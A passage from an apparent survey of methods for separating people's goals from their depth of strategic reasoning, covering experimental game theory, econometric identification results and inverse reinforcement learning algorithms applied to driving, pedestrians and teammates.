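Crawford and Iriberri also discuss an experiment in which Dorsey and Razzolini removed human opponents by offering people lotteries with the same incentives as a first-price auction. People still made choices equivalent to overbidding, though less than in real auctions. Reasoning about other bidders can't explain the overbidding in the lotteries, since there were no other bidders. Crawford and Iriberri attribute it to the difficulty of the problem, but risk aversion would explain it too. The extra overbidding in real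 auctions might come from beliefs about opponents or from the pleasure of beating them.

Charness and Levin had people work alone on a problem mathematically equivalent to the one behind the winner's curse. They still made the same mistake, so misjudging how others think can't be the whole cause. When Neugebauer and Selten had people bid against computers that bid at random, more people underbid than overbid at first. A stable taste for safety or for winning should have raised bids from the start, so the result suggests that people learn some of their overbidding from seeing what others bid.

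### Changing beliefs or goals alone

An experimenter can separate goals from depth by changing one and holding the other fixed, or by asking people for their beliefs, as Gill and Rosokha did in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If people are told that their partner is a computer that plays the equilibrium, they learn both that it has no feelings and how it will behave, so the effects of the two are mixed. It might be better to program the computer to accept and refuse offers as often as earlier human players did. People would then have the same reason to fear a refusal as with a human partner, and any fall in their offers would mostly measure how much they had cared about the partner.

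An experimenter can also keep the opponents human and change what people believe about their skill. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, did this in games where players move in turn. Expert players took advantage of opponents who were bad at backward induction, whether Rampal told them the opponent was inexperienced or they inferred it from the opponent's earlier play. Rampal shows that concern for the other player had no role in this behavior. A model in which people have limited foresight and are unsure of their opponent's foresight fitted the data better than level-k or quantal response models.

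Chess players provide similar evidence. Kawagoe and Takizawa describe experiments by Palacios-Huerta and Volij in which grandmasters followed the equilibrium of the centipede game perfectly, and people played closer to equilibrium against more rational opponents. We would expect this if people pass because they doubt the other player's reasoning. But Kawagoe and Takizawa question whether chess skill is a good measure of backward induction, and people might also feel less generous towards a grandmaster than towards a fellow student.

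Changing goals directly has the same difficulty. Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (*Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, 2016) induced particular attitudes towards other people's payoffs to find out whether unprompted players behave like individualists. A player prompted to be generous may also start to expect generosity from others, which would add a selfish reason to pass to the kind one.

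## What extra data can separate goals from depth

An observer needs recordings of more than one kind of merge to tell whether a driver brakes out of patience or because the other car seems certain to come in. Such recordings might be enough if the driver's own payoffs stay the same while something else changes what the other driver is likely to do. Kneeland used this condition, called an exclusion restriction, to measure orders of rationality when payoffs were known. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, work out what an observer can learn from it without knowing the person's goals or beliefs.

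### Changing only the other player's payoffs

Suppose two players each choose between actions 1 and 0. Let B be the probability that a person gives to the other player choosing 1. Under noisy choice, the person chooses action 1 with probability

P = F(α + β·B),

where F is an increasing function that describes the noise. α is the advantage of action 1 over action 0 when the other player chooses 0, and β is how much that advantage changes when the other player chooses 1. Both come from the person's goals. (This α is not the noise parameter of earlier sections, which equals 1 here.) An observer who knows F can reverse it and calculate

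S = F⁻¹(P) = α + β·B.

With the usual noisy-choice formula, S is the log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). For a main-road driver deciding whether to brake, α is minus the disutility of delay, β is the disutility of a near miss, and B is the probability that the ramp car merges.

Suppose main-road drivers of one kind pass three ramps that differ only in how much room the joining driver has. The room affects the main-road drivers only by changing what the joining driver is likely to do, so α and β are the same at all three ramps. The main-road drivers brake 73% of the time at the short ramp, 50% at the medium one and 27% at the long one, so S is 1, 0 and −1 respectively.

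Subtracting one equation from another removes α:

S₂ − S₁ = β·(B₂ − B₁).

Dividing two such differences removes β as well:

(S₃ − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁) = (B₃ − B₁) / (B₂ − B₁).

The left side depends only on behaviour and the right side only on beliefs. Here the ratio is 2, so the probability the drivers assign to the car coming in falls twice as much from the short ramp to the long one as from the short ramp to the medium one. The observer learns this without knowing anything about what the drivers want.

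The observer still doesn't know how high the beliefs start or how far they fall. Three ramps give three equations, but there are five unknowns: α, β and three beliefs. A fourth ramp would add one equation and one more belief, so the observer is always two short. Let μ stand for B₁, λ for B₂ − B₁, and R for the ratio above, calculated for any ramp. Then

B = μ + λ·R, β = (S₂ − S₁) / λ, and α = S₁ − μ·β.

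Once the observer picks μ and λ, everything else follows. All of these explanations fit the drivers perfectly:

| Cost of delay | Cost of a near miss | Belief at short ramp | Belief at medium ramp | Belief at long ramp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |

The table includes both the patient driver and the hurried driver of the original example. But the data do rule out some goals, because beliefs must lie between 0 and 1. S can't be lower than minus the cost of delay, and it is −1 at the long ramp, so a delay must cost at least 1. S can't be higher than the cost of a near miss minus the cost of delay, and it is 1 at the short ramp, so a near miss must cost at least 1 more than a delay. If the observer knows that a near miss costs 4, a delay must cost between 1 and 3.

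### Fixing the two constants

The simplest way to close the gap is to assume that people's beliefs are correct in two of the situations. Suppose ramp cars come in 75% of the time at the short ramp and 50% at the medium one, and the drivers know this. Then β is 4 and α is −2, and the drivers must believe that ramp cars come in 25% of the time at the long ramp. The observer can compare that belief with the actual rate there to measure the drivers' error.

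Valid statements of belief for two situations would also separate goals from depth. But Aguirregabiria and Xie cite evidence from Rutström and Wilcox that asking people for their beliefs before a game can seriously change how they play it.

The observer can partly test whether beliefs are correct. If they are correct in at least three situations, the ratio calculated from S must match the ratio calculated from the other players' actual choices. A mismatch shows that some beliefs are wrong, but wrong beliefs can also produce a match. If ramp cars really come in 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, every row of the table passes the test, including the two in which the drivers are wrong at every ramp. People who always expect too little change, or who are always too pessimistic by the same amount, can also pass.

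The method also depends on how deeply people reason. A level-1 driver expects the joining driver to behave like level 0. If the level-0 anchor is the same at every ramp, the level-1 driver's belief is too, so S doesn't change and the extra ramps provide no information about α and β. Aguirregabiria and Xie exclude this case by requiring that the person's choices vary. Changing only the other player's payoffs can therefore help reveal the goals of people who reason at least two steps, but for level-1 people it reveals only that they don't respond.

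For deeper thinkers, a level-k model with a known anchor could supply the missing constants. If the observer also knows the joining drivers' payoffs, the model gives a specific belief at each ramp for each level. The observer can then calculate α and β for any assumed level from two ramps and test that level with a third, unless two levels predict the same ratio.

### Matching pennies and a coordination game

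Aguirregabiria and Xie applied their method to a matching pennies experiment by Goeree and Holt, with 25 people in each role. The column player earned 80 cents if the two players chose different actions and 40 cents if they chose the same one. The row player wanted to match, and one of the row player's payoffs varied:

| Row player's payoff if both choose 0 | Row players who chose 1 | Column players who chose 1 | S for column players |
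| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 cents | 52% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 320 cents | 4% | 84% | 1.66 |
| 44 cents | 92% | 20% | −1.39 |

The column players' payoffs never changed, so their behaviour must have changed because their beliefs did. The ratio is −0.93 when calculated from S and −0.83 when calculated from the row players' choices. Those values are close for so few people, and none of the tests came near to rejecting the hypothesis that beliefs were correct.

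This game needs only one extra assumption, because its symmetry makes β equal to −2α. If the column players correctly expected 4% of row players to choose 1 in the 320-cent version, then α is 1.8, and they expected 88% to do so in the 44-cent version. But the choices fit equally well if α is 3.6 and the column players expected 27% and 69%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that column players knew the direction in which row players' choices would shift, but weaker evidence that they knew the size of the shift.

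This method can't separate the row players' goals from their beliefs, because their own payoffs changed. In the 320-cent version, 96% of them chose 0. They may have expected the column player to choose 0 fairly often, or they may have valued 320 cents far more than 80.

The second application uses an experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels. People in groups of 4, 7 or 10 chose between a safe amount, from €1.50 to €13.50, and a risky option. The risky option paid €15 if at least a certain share of the others also chose it, and nothing if they didn't. Changing the required share doesn't alter what success or failure pays, but it does alter the chance of success, so it works as an exclusion restriction. These are the estimates for groups of seven with a safe amount of €3:

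| Share of the others needed | Estimated belief that enough will join | Actual chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27% | 7% |
| Two-thirds | 36% | 77% |
| One-third | 56% | 99.9% |

People understood that a lower requirement made success more likely, but they greatly underestimated how much. The same pattern appeared in groups of 4 and 10, though the evidence that their beliefs were wrong was weaker in groups of 4.

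The estimated utility of money was also far from linear. People seemed to like risk when the safe amount was small and to avoid it when the amount was large. Most laboratory estimates of strategic depth assume that utility equals money, and Aguirregabiria and Xie warn that this assumption can lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about beliefs.

These estimates depend on where the researchers assumed that beliefs were correct, which was generally in the situations that came closest to passing the test. With a safe amount of €13.50, the test didn't reject correct beliefs, but the resulting estimates broke the rule that more money should be worth more. Aguirregabiria and Xie take this as a sign that beliefs were wrong there.

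The estimates are also averages over people who may reason to different depths. The published version, *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2021), gives conditions for identifying each individual's utility and beliefs without restricting how people differ.

### A second opponent in the meet-or-avoid game

In the meet-or-avoid game, the observer could not tell the person's goal from one choice against an opponent who wants to avoid them. Suppose the observer also sees the same person face an opponent who wants to meet them. This changes only the opponent's payoffs. As before, level-0 players go Right, and everyone but the observer knows both players' goals.

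A level-1 person expects either opponent to go Right. A level-2 person expects a level-1 opponent, and a level-1 opponent who wants to meet goes Right, where they expect the person to be. People at both levels therefore expect the new opponent to go Right, so they go Right themselves if they want to meet and Left if they want to avoid the opponent.

At level 3, someone who wants to meet still goes Right. Someone who wants to avoid reasons that the level-2 opponent expects them to go Left, and will go Left to meet them, so they go Right. Each entry in this table gives the choice against the opponent who wants to avoid, followed by the choice against the opponent who wants to meet:

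| Person's level | Wants to meet | Wants to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Right, Right | Left, Left |
| 2 | Left, Right | Right, Left |
| 3 | Left, Right | Left, Right |
| 4 | Right, Right | Right, Right |

If the person can only be at level 1 or 2, each of the four combinations of goal and level produces a different pair of choices, so the observer learns both. The choice against the new opponent reveals the goal, and the other choice then reveals the level. The observer still infers the goal correctly if the person reasons one step against one opponent and two against the other. This matters because people's depth varies a lot between games.

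Once level 3 is possible, Left then Right fits a level-2 or level-3 reasoner who wants to meet, but also a level-3 reasoner who wants to avoid. If all three levels and both goals are equally common, a person who makes these choices wants to meet with probability two-thirds. Once level 4 is possible, Right then Right is also ambiguous. Still, only someone who wants to avoid would choose Left then Left or Right then Left. So the observer can sometimes be sure that a person wants to avoid, but never that a person wants to meet.

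The observer may also not know the anchor. If level-0 players go Left instead, every entry in the table reverses. If the observer considers both anchors but only levels 1 and 2, they can still infer the level, because a level-1 person makes the same choice twice and a level-2 person switches. But each pair of choices fits both goals, so the observer learns the person's depth but nothing about their goal.

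The observer could separate goals from depth by having the person play against a machine that the person knows always goes Right, because the observer would then know what the person expects. Anyone who reasons at least one step will go Right if they want to meet the machine and Left if they want to avoid it, whatever their level or anchor. This assumes that they feel the same way about meeting a machine as about meeting a person.

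### Bounds from rationality alone

An observer who doesn't want to assume correct beliefs or an anchor can still assume that people choose best responses to some belief. *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, 2008) studies what this assumption reveals about payoffs. The paper calls it level-k rationality, but the assumption is closer to Kneeland's orders of rationality than to level-k models, because it allows every belief that survives a given number of steps of reasoning, while a level-k model picks out one.

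Their first example is about two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. In a version with numbers, a firm that enters alone earns t, a firm that shares the market earns t − 3, and a firm that stays out earns 0. The value of t can differ between the firms, and each firm knows both values, but the observer knows neither. A rational firm that enters must have t of at least 0, since otherwise it would expect to lose money whatever it believed the other firm would do. A rational firm that stays out must have t of at most 3.

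Suppose the observer learns that the rival's t is 5, so the rival will enter whatever happens. A firm that is only first-order rational might still expect the rival to stay out, so its entry still shows only that its t is at least 0. But if the observer assumes that the firm is second-order rational, and so knows the rival will enter, the lower bound rises to 3.

An observer with no direct information about t can use the share of markets that both firms enter. Under first-order rationality, this share is at least the share of markets where both firms have t above 3, and at most the share where both have t above 0. Second-order rationality lowers the upper limit, because it rules out joint entry when one firm's t is above 3 and the other's is between 0 and 3.

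In this game, steps of reasoning beyond the second order do not tighten the bounds. When both firms have t between 0 and 3, any outcome is possible however far they reason. From the second order on, the bounds match those from Nash equilibrium, provided the observer allows for firms that randomise and for more than one equilibrium. In games where each firm has private information, the bounds can keep tightening with every step. They approach the equilibrium result if there is only one equilibrium, but remain looser if there are several.

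Each extra step narrows the range of possible goals but adds an assumption about depth. In the numerical example, a firm with t = 1 that wrongly expects its rival to stay out will enter, and an observer who assumes second-order rationality will conclude that the firm's t is at least 3. The first-order bounds are wider but hold for anyone who chooses a best response. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer add that the data can sometimes contradict an order of rationality, which puts an upper limit on how far people in that dataset reason.

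### When the noise is also unknown

The observer needs to know F to calculate S from the choice probabilities, but Aguirregabiria and Xie show how an experimenter can avoid assuming it. The experimenter offers people a randomly chosen bonus, such as extra points towards a grade, for taking action 1 whatever the other player does. At the bonus where half of them take action 1, the bonus cancels out α + β·B, so S is minus that bonus. The bonus has to be negative if people already favour action 1. The experimenter can work out F from how choices change around that point.

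*Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors* (Xie, 2022) obtains payoffs, beliefs and the distribution of private information together, from choice data alone. Private information is what makes a player's choices look random to everyone else. The method uses a variable for each player that affects only that player's payoffs and can change continuously, such as a firm's own costs.

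The key step is to compare situations in which a player takes an action equally often. When there are two actions, equal probabilities mean that the action has the same expected advantage over the other in each situation, which gives the observer a restriction on the player's beliefs that holds whatever the noise distribution F.

Xie still has to assume that beliefs are correct in a finite number of situations. This is much weaker than assuming equilibrium everywhere, and Xie argues that it is reasonable where people have experience. Firms may have learned what to expect in familiar market conditions and still be wrong about unusual ones. Drivers may predict one another well at a ramp they use every day. These assumptions identify beliefs exactly in games with two players, but only narrow them down in games with more. Games with more than two actions need further assumptions about the noise.

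### Changing what comes later

Planning ahead creates the same difficulty without any other players. Imagine a driver on an empty road who can take a rough lane that leads past some roadworks or a smooth lane that ends there. Let α be the immediate advantage of the rough lane (a negative number), r the value of avoiding the delay one step later, and γ the discount factor. Then

S = α + γ·r,

which has the same form as before, with the discount factor in the place of the belief.

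Suppose drivers with γ = 0.5 take the rough lane half the time, and drivers with the same rewards but γ = 0.75 take it 73% of the time. S rises from 0 to 1 as γ rises by 0.25, so r must be 4 and α must be −2. But if the observer doesn't know the discount factors, they could also be 0.75 and 0.875, and then r = 8 and α = −6 fit just as well.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for people who plan ahead indefinitely and choose noisily. In a single environment, let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′, and λ the amount of noise. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

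f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, with the sum taken over all possible next states s′. The number v(s) is how much the person values being in state s, including everything that may follow. With n states and k actions, there are n·k rewards to find but only n·(k − 1) independent choice probabilities, which leaves n numbers free. If v is 0 everywhere and λ is 1, the formula gives the log-frequency reward from Rawat and Rust's example, in which every action looks like something the person does for its own sake.

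The second theorem uses two sets of behaviour produced by the same rewards under different discount factors or different effects of actions. Comparing them gives n·k equations for 2n unknown state values. If the two settings differ enough for these equations to determine at least one set of values up to a constant, the observer can infer the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Two settings are typically enough. Changing the environment is usually more practical, because it's hard to change how patient somebody is.

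A known deadline can also provide the variation, because people with five steps left plan differently from people with one. Cao and colleagues show that this variation can identify rewards that don't change over time, as long as the person's actions affect where they spend their time in enough different ways. For example, a person who has to alternate days between home and work gives no evidence about which place they prefer.

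All these results assume the observer knows the planning model, including the discount factor and the amount of noise. A driver who considers only the current step ignores the roadworks, so S equals α in both settings. An observer who assumed this driver was planning ahead would conclude that the driver doesn't mind delays.

More varied data might distinguish a fixed planning depth from discounting of the future. As the roadworks are moved farther ahead, a driver with a fixed planning depth stops responding at some distance, while a driver who discounts the future responds a little less each time. This test works only if the driver responds to the roadworks at some distance and has no rough sense of what lies beyond the planned steps. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors.

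Economists often fill the gap instead by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, which supplies exactly the n missing numbers. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial-fiction readers in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the error may show only once the environment changes, as with the log-frequency reward.

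### How much variation is enough

Many real situations combine both problems, since firms and drivers care about what others do now and about what happens next. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study which changes help identify payoffs in such games. Changes in how actions affect the future help separate current payoffs from later ones, while changes in the rival's behavior help show how the player's payoff depends on the rival. More of one kind of change cannot fully make up for a lack of the other.

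They also count how many patterns of rival behaviour an observer needs. With one rival who has two actions, the observer needs three patterns and two sets of rules for how actions affect the future. In a one-off game with known beliefs, two patterns would be enough to find α and β. The third is needed because some payoffs are the same whichever action the player takes now, and affect choices only through where the game goes next. With five such rivals and many states, the observer needs 33 patterns if the rivals' effects can interact in any way, but only seven if those effects add up.

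Having enough patterns doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. In the simple equation,

β = (S₂ − S₁) / (B₂ − B₁).

If the two beliefs are 0.50 and 0.51, an error of 0.1 in the difference in S becomes an error of 10 in β. According to Liu and Lin, if rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, measuring the effect of one rival takes about a hundred times as much data. Measuring an effect that depends on two rivals jointly takes about ten thousand times as much.

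They illustrate this with American Airlines' decisions about which US routes to fly from 2016 to 2019, with Southwest as the rival. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 cases, so the data contain little about how American behaves when Southwest is absent. Even for the best-measured payoff difference that depends on Southwest, the 95% confidence interval was 52.7 log-odds units wide, while American's observed behaviour covered a range of only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that width would take roughly 35 times as much information.

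This calculation assumes that American responds to what Southwest actually does. Drivers who reason one step instead respond to an imagined level-0 driver. For them, even large changes in how ramp drivers behave may leave B unchanged, in which case the observer would have no variation in beliefs to use.

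## Algorithms that estimate goals and depth together

Tian and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates drivers' goals and strategic depth from recordings of real driving. Such recordings are limited, and nobody designed the situations in them to separate the effects of goals from those of depth. An algorithm may have only a few dozen examples of one kind of merge, so it needs assumptions to make up for what the data lack.

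### Alternating between depth and goals

Three weights describe a driver's goals: safety (keeping a distance from obstacles), progress (driving fast and reaching the target lane) and comfort (avoiding hard acceleration). The algorithm starts from a guess at both drivers' weights, then repeats three steps.

The first step works out how a driver with those weights would behave at each level. The anchor is a driver who treats other cars as stationary objects, and a level-k driver gives action a in situation s the value

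Q_k(s, a) = E[r + γ·max_b Q_k(s′, b)],

where r is the reward for this half-second, s′ is the situation that follows, and the average is over what the other driver might do at level k − 1. The noisy-choice formula turns these values into a probability π_k(a|s) for each action.

The second step compares these predictions with what each driver did. All levels start out equally likely, and after each action

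P(k | actions so far) ∝ π_k(a|s) × P(k | earlier actions),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The third step changes the weights a little in the direction that most increases

Σ_k P(k | ξ)·log P(ξ | k, ω),

added up over all recordings. Here ξ is one recording and ω stands for the weights. The algorithm then goes back to the first step with the new weights, and stops when they settle.

The estimate of depth depends on the estimate of goals. Suppose a main-road driver brakes, and the current estimate is that the driver is patient. With the payoffs used earlier, a patient driver brakes with probability 0.95 at level 1 and 0.27 at level 2, so the driver is at level 1 with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27) ≈ 0.78. If the current estimate were "hurried" instead, this probability would be 0.94, because a hurried level-2 driver hardly ever brakes.

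How far the algorithm adjusts its estimate of the cost of delay after the driver brakes also depends on the probability it assigns to each level. For a patient level-1 driver, lowering the estimated cost by 0.1 raises the probability of braking by less than half a percentage point, because braking was already almost certain. For a patient level-2 driver, the same change raises it by two percentage points.

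The third step is also biased, because it increases a sum equal to the ordinary log-likelihood of the recording, plus a constant, minus the entropy of the driver's level (the remaining uncertainty about it). If two sets of weights explain a recording equally well, the sum is larger for the set that leaves less uncertainty about the level, so depth can look better determined than it is.

The calculation assumes that each driver knows the other's weights and stays at one level throughout an interaction. Tian and colleagues question the fixed level because they noticed in the traffic data that drivers sometimes seem to compete at the start of an interaction to be the one who reasons further.

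### Simulated players and real merges

Tian and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated players whose goals and levels they had chosen, with 30 interactions in a version of Pac-Man and 30 in a merge. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones in both. But these players followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumes, including its level-0 anchor. The test is therefore good evidence that the calculation works if people think this way, but it doesn't show whether they do. Tian and colleagues describe the comparison with rival methods on these data as mainly a sanity check.

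The next experiment used 45 real merges from the INTERACTION traffic dataset, 30 for training and 15 for testing. Both baselines used the same three features. One assumes every driver reasons at level 1, and the other assumes each driver is a follower who already knows the path the other car will take.

| Assumption about the drivers | Average distance from the real paths | Correct decisions about yielding |
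| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels inferred | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Each follows the other's known path | 24.02 | 60% |

In one test merge, both drivers sped up, then the joining driver eased off slightly, and finally the main-lane driver slowed and the joining driver merged. The algorithm reproduced this sequence. The follower method had the joining driver give way instead, because each simulated driver adapted to the other's real path.

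With 15 test merges, the percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct merges, so a few unusual merges could change how the methods compare. Tian and colleagues don't say how they set each driver's level when simulating a test merge. If they inferred it from that same merge, their algorithm had an advantage over the level-1 method.

The three methods also disagreed about what drivers want:

| Assumption about the drivers | Joining driver cares most about | Main-lane driver cares most about |
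| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels inferred | A balance of all three | Progress and comfort |
| Everyone at level 1 | Safety and comfort | Safety and comfort |
| Each follows the other's known path | Safety and comfort | Safety in some runs, progress in others |

The trade-off between goals and depth appears in real data. In the same 30 recordings, main-lane drivers look cautious or keen to get ahead, depending on how the observer assumes they reason. The follower method even produced both results, depending on its random starting weights.

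Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the estimated weights can't be checked against them. Tian and colleagues find their estimates convincing because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others, which may well be true but is an intuition about what the weights should be. The better predictions are evidence for the combination of weights, levels and anchor, and a different combination might predict just as well.

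### Attitudes to risk and unfamiliar teammates

An earlier algorithm by Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, also estimates how people misjudge probabilities. It uses a standard formula in which a person treats a chance p of a good outcome as if it were

p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c).

In their simulations c is 0.5, so a 10% chance feels like 20% and a 90% chance feels like 59%.

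The simulated people have to leave a room by different doors without bumping into each other. A level-0 person gives way to whatever the other is about to do. Level-1 people therefore press on, and two of them can collide, while level-2 people hold back. In the later merging algorithm, which defines level 0 differently, level-1 drivers hold back, so a cautious person would be level 2 in one algorithm and level 1 in the other.

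Misjudging probabilities can make people seem to reason at a different depth. It leads level-1 people to underestimate the chance that the other person will give way, so they hold back more, and level-2 people to overestimate it, so they press on more.

From 100 simulated interactions, the algorithm identified the two people's levels correctly 86% and 92% of the time. The rewards it estimated had correlations of 0.87 and 0.89 with the true ones, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for a method that ignored both risk attitudes and depth. The algorithm still got about one level in ten wrong, even though it had the right model and the right anchor.

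Both algorithms assume that people know each other's goals. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) drops this assumption for teammates who have just met. Its algorithm starts from a short list of goals that a teammate might have. It works out what each person could have concluded about the other at each moment from the other's actions so far, then looks for the goals that best explain each person's behaviour given those beliefs.

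They tested it on a simulated medic and explorer who search for victims. The two can evacuate a victim only if both are in the same place, so the medic sometimes calls the explorer over. In one version, the list of possible goals included the true ones, and the algorithm learned these weights for the explorer:

| What the explorer cares about | True weight | Learned weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Going to the medic when called | 0.25 | 0.62 |
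| Searching | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Evacuating victims mattered most to the explorer, but the learned weights put it last. They still reproduced the explorer's behaviour almost perfectly. On Wu and colleagues' measure, an explorer acting on the learned weights differed from the original by 2.13, while one acting on the true weights differed by 2.25 through chance alone. The behaviour probably matched because answering the medic's call leads to an evacuation, so caring about either produces much the same actions.

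Even when the algorithm was given the explorer's exact goals, it estimated the medic's weight on evacuation as 0.25, while the true weight was 0.63. Wrong beliefs about the teammate were therefore not the main problem.

When the algorithm instead assumed that each teammate's goals were the opposite of the true ones, the learned weights never settled. An observer could at least tell from this that something was wrong. But when the list of goals only left out the true ones, the weights were stable and the behaviour was similar, so an observer may not notice smaller mistakes this way.

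### Planning depth that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues let planning depth change from moment to moment. For each participant, their method learns one reward function and four simulated planners that share it, each with its own depth and estimate of later rewards. Training adjusts the reward function to favour the participant's actions over those of the planners, and adjusts the planners to earn more reward. Afterwards, a separate network called a router learns which mixture of planners best predicts the participant's actions in each situation.

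They applied it to the highway driving task, with 47 participants, and to a game in which 52 participants crossed busy roads on foot within 30 seconds. The pedestrian planners looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly on road layouts and traffic scenarios it had not trained on:

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
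| Standard method, no limit on depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without any goals | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement for pedestrians came from using a single limited depth. Letting the mixture vary within an episode added 3 percentage points for pedestrians and about 4 for drivers.

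Imitation without goals still predicted best, though on the highway a simple rule based on time to collision did equally well. Someone who judged the methods by accuracy alone would therefore choose one that infers no goals.

The rewards changed much less than the predictions. Kim and colleagues compared each participant's reward from their method with the reward from the standard one. The average correlation was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, a little below the correlation between separate runs of the same method. This suggests that the inferred goals don't depend heavily on assumptions about depth. But the two methods share most of their design and learn from the same data, so they could share the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues don't treat the reward as the participant's true goals, and they don't use it to predict behaviour in new environments.

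They do show that the reward doesn't just copy behaviour, as the log-frequency reward in Rawat and Rust's example does. They divided the pedestrian task into ten situations, based on the participant's position and how close the cars were. Moving forward had a higher reward than waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often in six of them. A reward for getting across, combined with planning that accounts for cars, is at least a sensible explanation of why someone stops at the kerb.

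The inferred depth may not measure how far people look ahead. If the planners' estimates of later rewards were perfect, changing how many steps a planner looks ahead would not, on average, change the values it computes for its actions. The router may therefore be choosing between planners based on their estimation errors as much as on how far they look ahead.

The method also fixes the reward before the router estimates depth in each situation. Until then, all four planners count equally, so its depth estimates don't affect the goals it infers. Kim and colleagues tried training the reward and the router together, but accuracy on the training data fell by 4 to 5 percentage points.

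Questionnaires provide some independent evidence about the depth estimates. Pedestrians tended to plan less far ahead near a vehicle and drivers further ahead, and in both tasks more impulsive people tended to show a larger change. After controlling for task scores, the correlation between impulsivity and the size of the change was 0.42 for drivers and a statistically insignificant 0.25 for pedestrians. But the size of the drivers' change was only weakly reproducible when Kim and colleagues retrained the model, which makes it a less reliable measurement than the pedestrians' change.

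### A short horizon can fit a far-sighted person

A method may copy someone better when it assumes that they look only a few steps ahead. The person may be short-sighted, but *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) shows that this can also happen when the person is far-sighted and data is limited. The paper uses a lower discount factor to represent a shorter horizon.

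The explanation is overfitting. The higher the discount factor, the more patterns of behaviour could be optimal for some reward function. With only a few examples, many of these patterns fit, but most of them are wrong in situations the examples don't cover. A lower discount factor leaves fewer patterns to choose from.

Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss from acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. Let γ be the expert's true discount factor, γ̂ the assumed one, R the largest possible reward for one step, and N the number of examples. The first part of the bound comes from having limited data. It contains the factor

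R / ((1 − γ̂)²·√N),

and also grows with the number of patterns that could be optimal. The second part comes from assuming too short a horizon:

R·(1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ̂)).

If γ is 0.99, lowering γ̂ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the second part from 0 to 90R but divides the first part by at least 100. With few examples, the reduction can easily outweigh the increase. The bound is too loose to predict the best γ̂, because when γ̂ is near γ it usually allows losses far larger than are possible. But it does explain why the best γ̂ can be lower than γ.

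They tested this with two standard IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid task. The simulated experts all had a discount factor of 0.99, but a lower assumed value worked best at every amount of data they tried. To choose this value without knowing the true one, they fitted the reward to 80% of the examples and checked its predictions on the rest. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's behaviour.

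"Best" in these tests means the inferred reward led to the expert's action in more situations. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how close the inferred reward was to the true one. A horizon chosen this way is useful for copying a person from limited data, but treating it as how far ahead the person plans would make far-sighted people look short-sighted.

Some of Kim and colleagues' improvement might have the same cause. Their participants may look further ahead than the best-fitting planners do, and the shorter planners may fit better only because they are easier to train. Overfitting should be less of a problem in this study, though, because it had about 110 episodes from a typical pedestrian.

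### Several people with the same goal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies people who share a goal but differ in patience, such as doctors deciding when to take patients off ventilators. Some doctors do this sooner than others, possibly because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

Yao and colleagues' algorithms look for one reward function for everyone and a separate discount factor for each person. An outer search proposes a set of discount factors, and an inner step looks for a reward function that would make each person's behaviour optimal. They first had to rule out some unhelpful answers, because a simple extension of an existing method sometimes gave several people the same discount factor, which can't explain why they behave differently.

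How well discount factors can be identified depends heavily on the number of people observed. When Yao and colleagues simulated three experts and tried combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01, only the true combination fitted the experts' behaviour. With two experts in the simplest task, every combination fitted perfectly, each with its own reward function, but about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. An observer who assumed the wrong discount factors in that task would have had no sign of the error.

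The search over combinations used the experts' exact choice probabilities. One of the practical algorithms accepts any reward function that matches the experts closely enough, so more combinations can pass. The other recovered the order of the discount factors but not their values. In the simplest task, its estimates were about 0, 0.35 and 1, from which an observer could tell who was most patient but not how patient anyone was. The reward functions still worked well on new tasks in most cases.

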